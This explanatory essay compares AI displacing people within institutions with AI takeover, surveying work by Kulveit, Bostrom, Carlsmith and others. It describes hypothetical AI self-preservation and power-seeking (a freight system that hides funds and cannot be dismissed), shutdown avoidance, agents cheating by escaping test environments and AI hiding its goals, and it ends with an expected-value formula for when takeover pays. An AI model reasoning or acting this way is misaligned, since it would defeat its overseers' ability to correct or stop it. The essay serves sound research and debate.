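# AI that displaces people within existing institutions and AI that takes over as an actor in its own right

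## The two kinds of scenario

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad kinds of scenario in which people could lose their say over the economy and the state. In the first, AI does more and more of the work and decision-making inside companies, markets and governments that people still formally own and run. In the second, a highly capable AI pursues its own goals, acquires money and influence, and competes with people for control.

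Displacement means that AI replaces people in work or decision-making because it is cheaper or better, while people formally keep ownership and authority. If displacement accumulates until people have suffered a lasting loss of influence, the result is gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI seeking power. In a takeover, AI systems seize power for their own goals and disempower humanity in the process. An independent actor is an AI that controls resources and makes decisions for its own goals, rather than on behalf of an owner who can overrule it.

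### One freight company, two versions

A hypothetical freight company has three hundred trucks. In version A, it buys driving software because the software costs less per mile than drivers. Two years later it replaces the planners who assign loads and routes, since software can replan the whole fleet whenever a road closes. The remaining managers set prices, sign contracts and decide where to open depots. By now they approve several hundred software recommendations a day and overrule almost none, and a competitor that has dropped the approval step quotes prices faster. The board lets most of the managers go. The shareholders still own the trucks, the software licence and the bank accounts, and they collect the profits. The board can vote to switch the system off at any time, but the trucks would then stand idle for a while because hardly anyone left knows how to run the company.

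Version B starts with the same company and possibly the same software. The system puts part of the revenue into accounts that it controls and the shareholders cannot draw on. It spends this money on things no owner asked for, such as far more computing capacity than freight requires. It also pays lobbyists to press for safety rules that only a fleet run by such a system can meet. When the board votes to dismiss the system, the vote has no effect, because the system rents its servers under contracts it arranged itself, it alone holds the access codes to the trucks, and the new rules forbid the fleet to drive without it.

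In version B, the system pursues its own goals instead of the shareholders', ownership of at least part of the money has changed, and the system has the power to refuse, which the board would notice first. The system need not be more capable than in version A, since a program good enough to run the company there might be good enough to do everything in version B.

These differences occur together in the story, but they can also occur separately. A system might hold its own funds and spend them all on cheap, punctual freight, as its makers intended. Another might have goals that nobody intended but control no money and last only until the next audit. In a variant of version A, the shareholders own everything and the software has never resisted an instruction, but the board still cannot use the switch because a week without trucks would bankrupt the company. The shareholders have lost much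 of the control the switch gave them, and it is not obvious which of the two versions their situation resembles more.

### The basic terms

In both versions the freight system is an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little direction from people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, adds that an agent uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, taking actions on the web or handing tasks to other agents. A program that books the loads, reroutes the trucks and pays the tolls is an agent, unlike one that only answers a planner's questions about routes.

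The word "goal" is used here to describe behaviour. A system has a certain outcome as its goal if its actions tend to bring that outcome about, even when circumstances change or something gets in the way. This does not imply that the system feels, wants or is conscious of anything. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the capabilities they list, including deception, only by a system's observable outputs and the effects of those outputs.

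They recount an experiment that shows why the condition about changed circumstances matters. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" described the agent's behaviour equally well, and only moving the coin distinguished them. In version B, the freight system has goals of its own in this sense, because it directs its spending towards results that no owner set and continues to do so after the owners object.

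The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, meaning that its goals or tendencies conflicted with what people intended, because its training had allowed it to learn the wrong lesson. Misalignment can also arise when the training target is a poor measure of what people want. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A freight company would have the same problem if it trained its system to maximise recorded on-time deliveries and the system learned to alter the records.

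Misalignment is always relative to somebody's intentions, whether those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A freight system that does exactly what its shareholders want while eliminating the jobs a town wanted to keep is aligned with the shareholders but misaligned with the town. The term "misaligned" is therefore not enough to identify version B. In version A, the software could obey its owners perfectly throughout, and other people could still lose a great deal.

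The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" standard in his 2014 book of that name. It refers to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Pre-superintelligent AI is any AI below that level, from a chatbot that makes arithmetic mistakes to a system that runs a freight company better than any human manager but falls short of people in, say, physical repair work or diplomacy.

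Bostrom also wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Even the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, did not turn that lead into rule over all other countries, and perhaps could not have. The system in version B falls far short of such an advantage. Its shareholders cannot dismiss it, but a government could presumably still seize its servers, and rival companies could take its customers. An AI could therefore be an independent actor without having taken over anything larger than a freight company.

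An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. It need not kill anyone. Many writers would count a permanent loss of all human influence over the future as existential, even if everyone lived in comfort. Both displacement and takeover could cause an existential catastrophe, so the severity of the worst case does not distinguish them.

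### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI agents now finish software and research tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes systems that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. By October, when Anthropic published its filing for a stock-market listing, the share was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it,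 according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February, with about 30,000 agents at work. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised.

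The work people still do at these companies resembles the middle of version A, when AI has replaced the planners but not yet the managers. Anthropic distinguishes work by seniority. Junior employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's engineers can now mostly give Claude a goal and leave the method open, but large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. OpenAI gives a similar account of its researchers, who set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

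The pressure that removed the managers in the freight example is also already visible. As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic expects a large effect on other businesses. It argues that even with today's models, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because each employee directs a hierarchy of agents.

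Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and volume is a loose measure of progress. Anthropic itself says its count of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Outside checks also have limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from the inside and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the basis for the conclusion.

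Success at long tasks also does not translate directly into the automation of jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software. It pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and times them; where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or completion times from quality checks. By May 2026 the best measured model had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which the present set of tasks gives no reliable reading. Yet METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human testers lack the background that an established employee has. The tasks are self-contained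 and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such score. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. The tests leave out the kind of work a freight manager does when calming an angry customer or guessing whether a port will strike.

Even with those reservations, the displacement scenario starts from something already happening. Human-owned companies have handed much of their skilled work to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and their owners have kept the profits and the right to stop using it. Software laboratories are unusually well suited to this, so it remains unclear how far and how fast it will spread to freight companies, banks and ministries.

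### The question of the dividing line

Version B could differ in kind from version A, rather than being a later stage of it, because of the AI's capability, goals, economic independence or political power. Which of these marks the difference affects what to watch for. If it is capability, version B becomes a serious prospect only as AI approaches superintelligence, and test scores are the thing to track. If it is goals, a modest system with the wrong goals already belongs with version B, while an immensely capable but obedient one belongs with version A. If it is economic independence, version B begins when an AI can earn, hold and spend money that no owner can reclaim, which depends as much on contract and company law as on engineering. If it is political power, capability and money are not enough, and version B begins only when the system can shape the rules under which others try to restrain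 it.

The power to refuse, as in the freight example, may not be a separate candidate. If a system cannot be dismissed, there must be a reason, which could be its superior ability, its own money, protective rules, or only that its owners have forgotten how to run their trucks. Perhaps no single feature separates the two kinds of scenario, and an independent actor needs several at once. The order in which AI systems acquire these features would then matter, as would whether displacement could supply the missing ones by handing over money and authority one decision at a time.

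## How people could lose influence without any AI seeking power

In version A of the freight example, nobody set out to take control from the shareholders. The board approved each step because it saved money, and the software did what the board asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the same thing could happen to a whole society. They say ordinary progress in AI could leave people permanently "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even with no sudden jump in ability and no system grabbing power.

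They list six core claims, which are easier to test as five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them, through votes, purchases and strikes, and partly because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
2. AI can do that labour and thinking, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition rewards the companies, states and individuals that replace people, and penalises those that hold back.
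4. A loss of human influence in the economy, in culture or in the state makes losses in the other two more likely.
5. The combined loss can reach a point from which people have no realistic way back.

### Institutions that need people

An economy can serve people without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer in a rich country, who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agronomists, shippers and baristas keep a long supply chain going. Most of them do it for their own benefit, and none of them has to care about the customer. The customer only needs money, which most customers have because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and the share of output that goes to pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People are both the buyers and the sellers in most transactions,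 so markets mostly produce what people want. Markets also supply terrible things that some people want, as human trafficking shows.

Governments have similarly depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, since customs that ruin the communities that practice them tend to disappear with those communities.

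Countries that live on oil revenue partly show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while ordinary people have less say. Norway is one exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also kept taxing its citizens' work. Needing citizens less seems to allow a government to ignore them but not force it to. Every existing government still needs some people, so none shows how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

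A 2026 critique, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that institutions may already serve people less well than the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI threatens the mechanisms that keep institutions roughly in line with people's interests, which does not require that institutions satisfy everyone. If those mechanisms are already weak, the danger is closer, and remedies that rely on voters noticing the problem seem less likely to work.

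### AI that removes the need

Earlier machines left people other work to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do and how to use the answer. AI can increasingly make those judgments too. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) compares human work to a ladder. When industrial machines took over certain physical tasks, people climbed to work that required intelligence. If AI competes there as well, people may find no higher rung. They may even climb down, because young people who expect to lose to machines have less reason to train and fewer successful adults to learn from. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect employers to stop developing skills that they plan to automate.

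Good wages in the early years of automation would be weak evidence that wages will stay good. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified trajectory, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

People have some influence over a state because it needs them to staff its security forces. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. A government that relies on people to carry out its orders must worry that they will refuse, and it cannot badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits from. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. They might also let a government predict unrest and shut it down before it built up any pressure.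 This could happen even if the machines had no ambitions and carried out every order as their designers intended.

### Competition that rewards replacement

The freight company laid off its managers after a competitor with no approval step began quoting prices faster. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of competitive pressure will be widespread. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. The law adds to this advantage, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income taxes, and AI has few equivalent costs. States feel the pressure as well, because a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that does not.

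Some of this pressure is already visible, as when Anthropic turned to an automated code reviewer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the pattern to government. Once AI allocates resources at machine speed, human deliberation looks like an avoidable delay, so officials delegate more. Their own skills then decline until they can no longer contest the system's decisions. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Airlines have used autopilots for much of flying for decades, yet their pilots still practise landing by hand. An organisation can pay to maintain a skill, though competition from a cheaper rival makes that harder.

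People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, describes a situation where such teams outcompete people working alone, but their output expresses values that people alone would not have expressed. For example, a newspaper whose reporters accept most of an assistant's suggestions might publish twice as many articles, with slightly different values reflected in them. If readers and advertisers reward the newspaper for publishing more, they also reward the change in values.

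AI could also respond to institutions' existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Media companies run many experiments to find out what keeps people looking at a screen. A more capable system could search for human weaknesses more thoroughly, and the most addictive product might still beat its competitors because it earns the most.

### Losses that spread

Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to illustrate how a loss of human influence in the economy can spread to politics and culture. The industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that build AI already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and the richer they become, the more they can spend opposing it.

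Remedies for one loss of influence can cause another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody is poor, but the state no longer needs citizens' work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of redistribution would leave people relying on the state to treat them well just as its reasons for doing so weaken. Regulating AI-made culture has a similar drawback, because it gives the state more power over what citizens read and hear.

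People can also use their influence over one institution to protect their influence over another. Voters who are angry about lost jobs can tax the companies that cut them, and many countries now ban tobacco advertising and tax tobacco companies heavily. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the connections between institutions don't inherently favour people losing influence or keeping it. The pressure towards loss comes from the incentive to replace people, which companies, ministries and media all face at the same time. The claim that losses reinforce one another therefore depends on the claim that competition pushes institutions to replace people.

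### Losses that become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not by itself mean that either loss has occurred. For example, a city depends completely on its electricity supply, but its council can still change the supplier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, yet have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials,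 and maintaining the supply chains they depend on is no longer profitable.

Terrible governments and economies have existed before, but they ran on human labour and tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. A fully automated one could survive without meeting those needs. Strikes would not disrupt it, it could suppress revolts, and few people would still know how to run things themselves. This is the least tested part of the argument, because no society has ever stopped needing its people. Kulveit and colleagues show that an old safeguard, the need for human labour, would be gone, but they do not show that people could find no other.

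### An economy with nothing to buy from people

Andrew Critch and David Krueger (later one of Kulveit's co-authors) had already set out the economic part of the argument in 2020, in a research agenda known as ARCHES. A year earlier, Paul Christiano had described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning helps people to "get what we can measure".

ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, describes a scenario in which idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. Other autonomous corporations appear in mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the first group with raw materials. Most trade then takes place between non-human entities. This future is bleak for many people, but it threatens human survival only once some combination of these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people. Most people would then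 have nothing to offer the corporations in return for sparing a river or a wheat field, and so no power to bid for the preservation of their own species.

Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even by unanimous agreement. The machine economy could be prepotent as a whole even if no single corporation in it was. They think such an economy would be deadly by default, because people need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can operate on the seabed or on Mars. An economy that used resources and released waste without regard for people would eventually deprive them of one of these, unless the leading corporations agreed to protect people for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

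However, there are ways to influence a company other than buying and selling. A government with a working police force, for example, can close a mine without outbidding anyone for it. The economic story therefore needs an explanation of why governments would fail to step in, which *Gradual Disempowerment* offers in its premises about the state and culture.

### Would owning capital protect people?

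Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who no longer earn wages could live on what they own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them could drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because computing power is quick to produce. If their pay stayed high anyway, a government could tax it at more than half and give the money to people. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital, but people would still hold it.

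Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, take the reply to its extreme. They argue that labour and capital have so far complemented each other, since hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them, but that robots would supply the hands. Inequality could then increase without limit, until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors controlled whole galaxies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists the forecast's assumptions, which include that people remain the main holders of capital, that they keep investing sensibly although machines outthink them, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, at any scale.

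Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that people would remain the main holders of capital even if peace and the rule of law lasted. He points to the landed aristocracy as a precedent. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment. Yet landowners became minor players within one or two centuries, because the growth was in factories, canals and railways, and most of it went to new firms. Investing across the whole economy through index funds does not solve the problem, because these funds hold established companies, while some of the fastest-growing new ones hardly need outside investors.

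Millidge's argument about dilution is simple arithmetic. If the original owners keep a fraction *k* of their share of the economy with each new generation of companies, and new wealth quickly dwarfs the old, then after *n* generations their share is about *kⁿ* of what it was. If *k* is 0.99, the share halves after about 69 generations. If *k* is 0.5, which Millidge estimates is probably more than incumbents have managed in the past, it falls below 1% of its original level after seven. Faster growth shortens the generations, so the share shrinks sooner.

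But the landowners lost their position to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share in this way, the newcomers would have to be AI systems that can keep what they earn, or companies that no person effectively owns. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward this, since an owner can let an AI make money without oversight and still own the proceeds. Millidge himself thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy.

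His other point is that owners could lose influence over their companies even if AI owned nothing. Shareholders already know little about the companies they own, and managers make most of the decisions. The owners of a fast-moving company run by AI would know even less. The freight shareholders were in this position, with property rights that were intact but of little use.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson's essay that property rights hold only as long as a state enforces them, and that a person can remain the nominal recipient of income without controlling it. For example, British kings once had a large say in the customs collected and could spend the money. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has either power. Davidson answered that capital relies on the state today as well. A further reply on Kulveit's behalf said the difference is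 that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, a beheading and the overthrow of another king, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

People might use politics to protect their property and each other. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by proposing redistribution, perhaps focused on people who lose their jobs, and by saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They will probably keep these powers in law, but governments might not continue to respect them. Carvalho thinks that once wealth and military strength no longer depend on the size of a population, elites will have no incentive to support a universal basic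 income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

Owning capital protects some people better than it protects most people. Davidson accepts that citizens could lose their influence once states and companies no longer needed their work. He finds it much harder to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the largest AI companies, could lose theirs. They are few, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reasons to agree on how to avoid losing power. He thinks a scenario in which AI serves its users faithfully and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

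Kulveit answered that he expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution and its interests, and the person at the top to serve the institution more than control it. That person would approve decisions that the system had in effect already made. If the systems instead served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight the change. Davidson asked why the people in office would not see this coming and adjust the AI's goals.

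Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit maintains that the scenario holds even if AI does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He concedes that the scenario would not hold if alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. An AI that served a ministry perfectly could be aligned in the weaker sense and still contribute to the harm.

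Davidson also built the strongest version of the scenario he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete with systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. To keep up, people must use systems that spend more than 99% of the value they produce on ends no human cares about and leave people the rest. Users prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful AI, and people adopt ideologies that make the arrangement seem reasonable. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. One of his doubts is that the mild misalignment might not last, because vast numbers of AI researchers could work on fixing it during the decline.

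The argument is much stronger as a forecast that most people will lose influence than as a forecast that everyone will. A lasting loss of influence by nearly all citizens would still be a disaster, even if a few hundred people kept control.

### Would societies resist?

People who are losing their jobs and their say in public affairs might fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual decline for including only reinforcing feedback, in which each change leads to more of the same, as when a company's profits pay for lobbying that increases its profits. Societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change, as when layoffs provoke a strike that stops the layoffs. Jedlička finds such feedback missing both from *Gradual Disempowerment* and from a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate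 until society collapses. The populations in these scenarios therefore slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

History gives reason to expect opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in the Writers Guild of America's campaign for rules on AI, hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines hostility between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions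 and rules.

People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A healthy bank can fail if its customers withdraw their money because they believe it will fail. In the same way, Jedlička argues, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them.

His term "social singularity" builds on this. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as an explosion of machine intelligence. A social singularity is a break in the life of a society that happens because people expect that threshold to arrive. They act as if AI had already reached it, or were certain to, and their response becomes powerful enough to change how companies develop AI or how states govern it. Ordinary protest or a delayed regulation does not qualify. A clear example would be voters who feared mass unemployment electing a government that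 closed the data centres years before machines could do most jobs, so that the prediction of mass unemployment helped to prevent it.

Jedlička does not claim to know that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt could strengthen the people it targeted, and society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect automated policing to make it far less effective. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, especially whether people would resist before governments could do without human police and soldiers.

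The nineteenth century supports both sides. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes. Later, according to Carvalho, the threat of socialist revolution led every advanced economy to build a welfare state, with pensions, unemployment insurance and public healthcare. But that threat came from workers whom factories and armies could not do without. If their strength came from being needed, resistance to AI has its best chance early on, when many people would still be doing well, perhaps with rising wages.

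### What the scenario does not assume

ARCHES deliberately avoids relying on superintelligence. Critch and Krueger observe that a virus can kill a more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system. The gradual scenario likewise only needs AI that is good and cheap enough to replace people in most of their work. Today's agents do not meet that high standard, but a collection of separate systems could, even if none of them was better than people at everything.

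People could also lose influence without any AI having hidden goals. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each system correctly follows its instructions. An inspector examining the software in version A of the freight company would find no deception or secret plan. The systems don't need a common purpose either. Rival companies can each use software that follows its instructions to undercut the others, and rival states can each automate their armies out of fear. This competition could even be harder to stop than a conspiracy, because there would be no conspirators to arrest and any company or country that stopped alone would fall behind.

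## The argument that a capable AI would pursue power for its own goals

In the displacement scenario, the software can obey its owners throughout. The argument for takeover starts with an AI that has goals nobody intended, and that seeks power because power would help it achieve them. Bostrom's 2014 book made the argument widely known, and he had already published its two central theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divided it into steps and estimated how likely each was. The core of the argument has four premises:

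1. Some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal.
2. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal.
3. Training does not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend.
4. A capable enough system could take power and keep it.

Carlsmith adds that it will be feasible to build such systems, that companies will have strong incentives to do so, and that the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that several kinds of disempowerment would fall well short of one. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the necessary systems would be feasible before 2070, and about a 5% chance that the whole scenario would occur. In 2022 he raised the second estimate to more than 10%. A long chain of uncertain steps has a low total probability even when each step is likely. For example, six steps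 at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Displacement shares only the beginning and end of this argument. It requires AI that is good and cheap enough to use and strong incentives to use it, and it could also end in catastrophe. It requires none of the four numbered premises. Software can replace a human planner even if it answers one routing query at a time, has no goals, does what its makers intended and could never win a fight.

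### Systems that act for a goal

A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. The takeover argument applies only to a system with more agency than that. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need before it could "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways nobody intended. Planning has to drive its behaviour. It has to carry out its plans, which people who resolve to go to the gym often fail to do. It also has to consider going rogue, whereas many employees never think about embezzling from their company.

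The AI also has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because customers want agents that can run an experiment or a week-long software project. He is less sure that companies will build systems with long time horizons. Few customers need an AI that plans indefinitely, but some want one that will help a company grow over the next five years. Long horizons could also arise by accident, for example if an AI trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

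### Why almost any goal favours power

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, to improve its own reasoning and technology, and to acquire more computers. An AI that wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach would have the same reasons. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI could pursue these goals without fearing death or enjoying power. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble rather than because they feel an urge to.

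A modest goal offers less protection against power-seeking than it seems to. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it has really made 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom also describes limits to the thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or for one with rivals of similar power. An agent might even change its own goals, for instance by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal so that others would trade with it.

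In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They proved that under most ways of assigning the rewards, it is at least as good to keep more options open. In a simple case, an agent can either enter a shutdown state or go through a door and choose between two other states. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, four put the highest reward behind the door and two put it on shutdown. With 99 states behind the door and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in one assignment in a hundred. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

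### Goals that nobody intended

Bostrom's other thesis, orthogonality, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent AI would not necessarily conclude that counting sand is pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking all his painful dental work for Tuesdays.

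Orthogonality shows only that such a mind is possible. Whether developers are likely to build one depends on how training works. Training can go wrong, as it did with the coin-collecting agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another case in which developers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad doubts that errors like these would grow into a desire for world domination. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The takeover argument depends on an AI that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. The known examples mostly involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for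 cancer faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as a dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, replies that a system trained on thousands of photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be small.

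But an AI can understand a value without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, although they could presumably have explained why that was wrong. A system could also hide its goals, but it would need to understand its situation to do so. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. An AI that planned to disempower people would have good reason to answer Thorstad's question as GPT-4o did. Good answers are therefore only weak evidence that an AI has good goals, though they don't suggest that it has bad ones.

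### When an attempt would make sense

An AI could have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in his earlier report, often neglected this. He proposes comparing the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears being caught, and how happy she is in her job.

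The same considerations can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, *G* the value it places on the power it would gain, *I* its aversion to what it would have to do along the way, and *F* how bad failure would be for it. The expected value of an attempt is then

*p*(*G* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F*

and the AI does better to attempt a takeover only if this exceeds *C*, the value of its best cooperative option.

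The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Its developers let it use part of a data centre, and it values this at 60. It would value controlling most of the world's computers at 100. To gain that control, it would have to lie and break into other systems, which its training has made it dislike and which it values at −10. If it failed, its developers would delete it, which it values at −50.

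If a takeover attempt has a 95% chance of success, it is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 50 = 83, which is better than cooperating. If the chance is 20%, the attempt is worth 0.20 × 90 − 0.80 × 50 = −22, which is much worse than cooperating. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, but takeover becomes the better option once the chance of success exceeds about 79%.

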